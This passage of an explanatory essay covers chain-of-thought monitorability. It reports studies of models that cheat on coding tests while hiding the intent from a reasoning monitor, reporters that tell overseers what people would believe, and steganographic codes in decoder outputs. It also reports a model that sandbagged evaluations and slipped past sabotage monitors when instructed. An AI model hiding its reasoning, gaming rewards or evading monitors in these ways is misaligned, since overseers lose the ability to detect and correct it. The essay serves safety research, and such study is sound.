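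*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that models that reason in continuous thoughts limit what an overseer can see, even if nothing in training rewards concealment. It suggests hybrids that keep part of the reasoning in words. The decoding successes described earlier are more encouraging, but they recovered expected steps in existing benchmarks, which is easier than finding a step that nobody expected.

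Models that don't write word by word aren't always harder to monitor. DiffusionGemma is a text-diffusion model, which drafts a block of text and refines it instead of writing one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* found it about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, even though it wrote less reasoning. But the tasks required many blocks of text, which the model writes in order, so much of its reasoning still passed through finished text. The result can't be extended to continuous thoughts, which may never become text.

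### Comparing the figures

The table lists the drawbacks of the main designs, including three designs that shorten reasoning. Losses are in percentage points of accuracy unless otherwise noted.

| Design | What is lost | Task | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept layer, trained jointly | 2.4 points | 200 bird species | Image classifier |
| Answering from the text alone | 6.2 points; 13.2 points | GSM8K; MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B |
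| Prover-verifier game | About 20 points | School maths | GPT-4 family, size undisclosed |
| Separate translator | 0.1 points, plus the cost of running a second model | School maths | Llama 2 7B |
| Smaller model, longer reasoning | Computation; amount depends on the models | Monitorability tests | Reasoning models of different sizes |
| Sparse weights | General capability; more with greater sparsity | Text prediction | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights |
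| Plain length penalty | 18.3 points for 63% fewer tokens | GSM8K | Llama 3.2 1B |
| Length penalty after mastery | 2.7 points for 37.5% fewer tokens | AIME | MiMo 7B |
| Surprise penalty | 1.5 points for 34% fewer tokens | Five maths sets | DLER 7B |

The losses for the three penalties at the bottom of the table measure the effect of requiring brevity, not of requiring decodability. The sparse-weight and longer-reasoning rows aren't in points of accuracy.

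Even the school maths results can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different models with different starting points and versions of the problems. The shortfall can also vary between versions of the same method. Kim and Lee's version of the prover-verifier game fell 34.7 points short of their solver, compared with about 20 points in the original. Kim and Lee suggest that part of the gap may have arisen because the prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

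The designs also had different benefits. Kirchner and colleagues showed that people judged solutions more accurately. Viteri and colleagues showed that the answer depended on the text, and Koh and colleagues showed that the units predicted their concepts. The separate translator has the smallest loss in the table, but its benefit has not been tested with people, so we can't conclude that it makes reasoning readable with the least loss.

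Several designs caused no clear loss in performance, and some improved it. The concept layer slightly reduced errors on knee x-rays, and answering from the text alone made no clear difference on ARC-Challenge, SVAMP or addition. In Lee and colleagues' translation game, rewarding fluent English improved the German translations as well.

Restricting an agent can't raise its best possible performance, because an unrestricted agent could always behave as if it were restricted. When a restricted model does better, either ordinary training must have missed something or the test must have favoured the restriction. The test favoured the restriction in Li and colleagues' work, where the shortened model gained 3.7 points on a programming benchmark because about 18% of the answers that had previously run past the length limit now fitted. Such gains could disappear with better training or a longer limit,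 while a bottleneck that carries too few bits for the task would still reduce performance.

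## How can the objective be met while the state stays undecodable?

A designer who accepts these losses may still end up with an agent that nobody can read. Training optimises a score from a trained decoder, a set of labels or a monitor, which is only indirectly related to human understanding. A system can raise that score while its private state stays as obscure as before. Language drift and leakage between named concepts are two examples.

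### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2017, learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs to learn from. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, *F*, turns a photograph *x* into a map, and another, *G*, turns a map *y* into a photograph. Two more networks penalise images that don't look like real maps or real photographs. The rest of the loss is

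‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

which is small if every image survives the trip there and back.

An agent with a trained decoder has the same structure. The photograph corresponds to the private state, the map to the public representation, and *G* to the decoder. The penalty for unrealistic maps keeps the representation looking like something people can read. The designers would hope that *F* records the photograph using the features a map shows, such as roads and buildings.

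The reconstructed photographs were nearly identical to the originals, even in details that the maps didn't show. One photograph had a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The map showed the roof as solid grey, yet *G* put the dots back where they had been. When Chu and colleagues boosted the contrast of the maps, they found faint, fine-grained variation in areas that looked blank.

They then damaged the maps to find out what *G* was using. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to notice, disrupted the reconstruction nearly as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards some fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied little from one pixel to the next had much less effect. Most of the information *G* used to reconstruct the photograph therefore came from the faint signal, not from the map that a person sees.

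An image has plenty of room for such a signal. A colour picture 256 pixels square contains 196,608 brightness values, and raising or lowering each value by one level would store one bit in it. The Sokoban agent's memory also takes up 196,608 bits, so if the agent published a picture of its plan, it could in principle hide its entire memory in the picture.

Chu and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a mismatch between photographs and maps. Many photographs correspond to the same map, because they differ only in details like roof colour or the position of trees. The loss requires *G* to recover these details, which an ordinary map doesn't show. This is another reason to reward an agent for revealing its plan instead of all its activations.

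Training also made the decoder, *G*, more sensitive to small changes in the map. Chu and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make *G* produce a photograph of their choice, and the change needed shrank as training went on. A decoder that trains alongside an agent can likewise become more sensitive to signals that people can't see.

One response is to damage the channel deliberately. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) adds a filter that strips fine detail from CycleGAN's images, and reports that another network trained on those images gets better at finding cell nuclei under a microscope. But like paraphrasing, a filter removes only the kind of code it targets. It would not help if *F* showed the wrong town every time and *G* reversed the substitution, as in the secret table of corners.

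### Reporting what people would believe

Labels from people can tie words to their ordinary meanings, but they create a different problem. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the source of the example with the diamond in the vault, describes this problem. A network called the reporter reads the internal state of the system guarding the vault and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter by watching the camera footage and supplying answers.

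Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training could produce, which fit correct labels equally well. The direct translator reports what the system represents about the diamond. The human simulator instead predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer.

The labels replace the private state *S* with *B*, what a person believes after watching footage *X*. Training therefore raises a bound on I(B; M) instead of I(S; M), where *M* is the reporter's answer. A human simulator can maximize I(B; M), but its answer depends only on the footage, so I(S; M | X) is zero and an overseer who has already watched the footage carefully learns nothing from asking.

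Mistakes in the labels make this worse, because training then favours the human simulator, which repeats them. Suppose people label 10,000 videos, and in ten of them a thief has fooled both the camera and the labellers. Both reporters give every answer with 99.9% confidence. The human simulator matches all the labels, so its average loss is 0.001 nats. The direct translator correctly says that the diamond is gone in those ten videos, which raises its average loss to 0.008 nats.

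Using only the videos that people feel sure about doesn't solve this, because people also feel sure when a good thief has fooled them. It is also unclear which reporter a network would learn more easily from perfect labels. Translation may be easier than modelling a person if the system represents the diamond's location in one convenient place, but it could be very complicated if the system reasons in terms that people don't use. A language model already trained on a great deal of human writing probably needs little extra training to predict what people would believe. Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies, including penalties for complicated or slow reporters, and describe situations in which each would fail.

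Another idea is to prevent the network from modelling people in the first place, by penalising the mutual information between its internal state and facts about human beings. But mutual information is defined only for things that vary, and human nature is the same in every training run, so a designer would have to repeat the training in many worlds with different kinds of people. The practical substitute is an adversary trained to extract facts about people from the network's state. The adversary must start without those facts, and if it is trained with little time or computing power, the network could store them in a form that the adversary fails to decode.

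The most useful check is probably to stage thefts that fool the labellers but not the experimenter. A reporter fails if its answer is that the diamond is safe. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the reporter may have learned to imitate a better-informed person, such as the experimenter, and could still give the wrong answer about a theft that would fool everyone.

Natural language autoencoders avoid human labels by rewarding reconstruction, but this makes private codes possible again. A designer can combine human labels with a reconstruction reward and hope that each catches the other's failures. However, a reporter could in principle satisfy both by describing the footage as a person would and adding a code for the reconstructor.

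### Clear text that doesn't show what mattered

A chain of thought can be easy to read but reveal little about how the model reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model rate chains of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed for the answer). These ratings are easy to collect, but a clear justification that the model made up after reaching its answer could get top scores on both.

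Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step instead. They cut a response off after every step, had the same model finish it 50 times from that point and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of step *a* after text *s* is its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

V(s) is the probability of reaching that answer from the text so far, and Q(s, a) is the same probability after the model adds the step. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

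The opening example is a response to a geometry problem in which two steps look like routine checking. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, and the probability didn't change. Later it wrote, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." It then found a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

When Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, answered maths problems, only about 2% of the steps in its responses were consequential. Du and colleagues asked larger models to find these steps from the text alone, and even the best got only about a ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. Du and colleagues then trained critics for the task. The table shows the share of steps in the critics' top 0.5% that were consequential, on held-out problems from the same datasets. The ceiling is the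 score of an estimate that uses half of the repeated runs.

| | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained critics | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Ceiling | 61–62% | 72% |
| Picking steps at random | About 2% | About 2% |

The critics' good result on wrong answers may be partly misleading. In those responses, the consequential step was often the last one, where the model just stated its answer, which is easy to spot. In responses with the right answer, the consequential steps are more likely to be where the model discovered something, and the critics missed most of them. Larger critics did little better than small ones, which suggests that the text lacks the information they need.

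However, a step with no advantage can still be essential. If a model never makes a mistake when adding fifteen numbers, it would reach the right answer from any point in its running total, so every step has an advantage of zero even if the model needs the total. Du and colleagues acknowledge this with a similar example from logic. They also report that the share of responses that were likely to succeed at every point rose from 24% to 61% when they switched on Qwen3-1.7B's longer "thinking" mode, and infer that the model had effectively solved more problems before it began to write. But the measurement lets the model keep reasoning after each cut, so a high probability of success at the start may only mean that the model can reliably work out the answer in the text.

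Their experiment with hints is more convincing evidence that a model's written reasoning can have little effect on its answer. They gave the thinking version of the model 100 stories about personal conflicts in which readers had strongly agreed that the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, the model disagreed with those readers 37% of the time. With a hint that the author was not in the wrong, it disagreed 95% of the time. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. The hint had usually settled the answer before the model wrote anything, just as the postcode did for the lending model.

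An overseer could run the same measurement instead of relying on the text, but that would take 15,000 continuations for a response with 300 steps. The result would show when the answer became likely, but not why.

### When the monitor's verdict enters the reward

In the cases so far, the text or message leaves something out, but training doesn't reward the model for the omission. Training does reward it when a developer uses a monitor to decide the model's reward.

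Suppose a model writes code and earns 1 point when its code passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, and cheating always passes. The developer adds a monitor that reads the chain of thought and deducts a point whenever the model admits to cheating there. Honest work now earns 0.6 on average and open cheating earns 0, but cheating without mentioning it still earns the full point. If the model cheats this way by chance, training will make it more common.

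Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found this pattern in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A monitor that read a model's reasoning detected cheating much better than one that saw only its actions. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward helped somewhat when the optimisation pressure was light. With more optimisation, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its chain of thought no longer revealed the intention.

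The same thing can happen even if no grader reads the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that a model usually writes its reasoning and its answer with the same weights, so training on the answer can also change the reasoning. Suppose graders penalise the lending model for mentioning postcodes in its decisions. Training makes the word less likely to appear in the decisions, and may do the same in the reasoning, while the postcode still affects who gets a loan. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* calls this spillover and notes that researchers have observed it. The problem arises when training penalises what the answer displays and the model can avoid the penalty without changing what it does.

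The problem can also develop gradually, over successive models. If people who rate a model's answers can see its reasoning, the reasoning may affect their ratings, which later models will be trained on. Developers may also use a monitor to find and repair tasks that reward cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that over many training runs, this could favour models whose cheating the monitor doesn't detect.

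### Should anyone train on a readable channel?

Some people conclude that developers should never train on anything they use to read a model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the Most Forbidden Technique". On this view, a reading method is most valuable as an independent check, and each use in training makes it less independent.

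*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, takes a more moderate position. It warns that directly supervising the reasoning may make it less faithful, but adds that this might also make models reason more safely, and that nobody yet knows how much pressure does serious harm. Supervision might be worth having if it greatly improved a model's behaviour and slightly reduced monitorability, but an unconditional promise never to supervise chains of thought directly would rule this out.

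Others expect some training to be necessary. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that keeping models monitorable might require interventions during training, or another model that translates their reasoning into text. The proposal from Fernando and colleagues also fits this view, since it makes decodability a training goal. There is also a commercial argument for such training. If other systems can easily understand a model's internal states, it may be cheaper to train small models to imitate that model.

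Much of this disagreement depends on what the developer rewards. In the coding example, the monitor penalised admissions of cheating. Suppose the developer instead rewards the model when a frozen monitor correctly predicts whether it cheated. The developer does this by adding to the reward λ times the logarithm of the probability the monitor assigned to the correct answer. The monitor assigns cheating a probability of 95% after an admission and 10% otherwise.

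| Behaviour | Reward when admissions cost a point | Reward when accurate prediction pays |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.11λ |
| Cheating openly | 0 | 1 − 0.05λ |
| Cheating silently | 1 | 1 − 2.30λ |

With the second reward, admitting to cheating always earns more than hiding it. The objection to optimising against a detector therefore doesn't apply in the same way to a reward for being easy to predict. But cheating openly now earns the most, so the developer can see the problem but hasn't fixed it. If the developer then deducts points for the cheating the model admits to, the model again has a reason to hide it.

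To give the reward, the developer also has to know whether the model cheated, which is possible only if someone can detect the cheating without the chain of thought. For subtler cheating, the label would be somebody's opinion, and the model could get the reward by telling the monitor what that person would believe.

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) accepts the case against this kind of training for today's language models but argues that a different design could avoid the most obvious failure. Byrnes starts from human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward system must respond to something inside the brain's own model of the world.

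On his account, this doesn't ruin the model because the brain updates beliefs and desires separately, beliefs to improve predictions and desires in response to reward. A reward that depends on reading the beliefs therefore changes what a person wants without directly making their beliefs harder to read. But in a language model, the same update can change both. In Dingeto's failed attempt, for example, the loss also trained the states that the reader depended on, and the target model made its activations easier to reconstruct by discarding information.

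Byrnes later added a correction that weakens the argument. Suppose the system's beliefs already allow for two deceptive plans, one that sets off the detector and one that doesn't. If the system happens to try the undetected plan, the reward will make it choose that plan more often, even though its beliefs stay the same. Separating beliefs from desires stops the reward from directly creating an undetectable plan, but not from selecting one that already exists. Nobody has yet shown how to build this separation into a competitive language model. One reader of the post suggested updating only the weights responsible for desires, but noted that such weights may not exist.

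Another reader pointed to a method that changes a model's prompt instead of its weights. An automated process rewrites the prompt to earn more reward, and people read the finished prompt to find out what the system has learned. Because they judge the prompt only after training, the training doesn't reward hiding things from them. But if they reject a prompt and start again often enough, their choices will also favour prompts that merely look acceptable.

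### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

OpenAI's policy is not to grade chains of thought while training reasoning models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the accompanying guidelines say that automated graders shouldn't be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

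The policy is simple, but companies have had trouble following it. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed in 2026 that graders had seen chains of thought during part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. An automated scan found the error afterwards. Anthropic made a similar mistake, which exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward in training that affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that Anthropic had already made an earlier error affecting Opus 4.6, and criticises the company for not changing its procedures enough in response.

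OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in its affected models, and seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores. Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft, mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. But it described a possible harm that these checks would miss. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only in those episodes, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal with hardly any change in its average monitorability.

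The affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so this would involve only 15 episodes in every million. (Redwood Research's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Even so, if the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood Research guesses, about 150 million of them would come from such episodes. Redwood Research puts the chance that the training suppressed signs of this kind at perhaps 3%. It also thinks spillover from training on outputs may well matter more than the accidents. If so, hiding the reasoning from graders would leave the larger problem unsolved.

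### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, says that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. An earlier OpenAI post, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, had described models' poor control as reassuring.

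Most of these findings come from tests in which the model was told to hide its reasoning, so they show what it can do more than what it normally does. OpenAI also saw no sign that Astra conceals reasoning in ordinary-looking text. It takes this to mean that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, where the model can leave a thought unwritten and still succeed. Guan and colleagues had seen a hint of this in earlier models, whose monitorability held up on average during training but dropped on some tasks they could do with less reasoning.

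The decline doesn't seem to be limited to those adversarial tests. According to Astra's model card, as quoted by The Stack, Astra has "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than Sol. The Stack also quotes Tomek Korbak, a lead author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* who now works at OpenAI, as "deeply worried" by the trend. He wrote that monitoring currently has no good substitute and that OpenAI is still investigating why monitorability is decreasing.

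Lower monitorability also makes Astra's other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better alignment, which it may be. But if the system that raised the flags relied partly on the chain of thought, a model that behaved just as badly but wrote less about it would also receive fewer flags. Checks that don't depend on the reasoning would help distinguish these explanations, and OpenAI says the results make such methods more important.

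OpenAI is now giving the measurements a larger role in its decisions. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. In December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, had proposed shared limits on how capable AI systems may become. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the criteria for the first limit would focus on monitorability.

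Using a monitorability score to approve or reject models puts some optimization pressure on the score, even if the score is never part of a reward. This pressure is much weaker than in reinforcement learning, because choosing the best of eight versions of a model provides at most 3 bits of selection, while a reward can act on millions of episodes. If a developer kept retraining until a model passed, the pressure would grow with each attempt.
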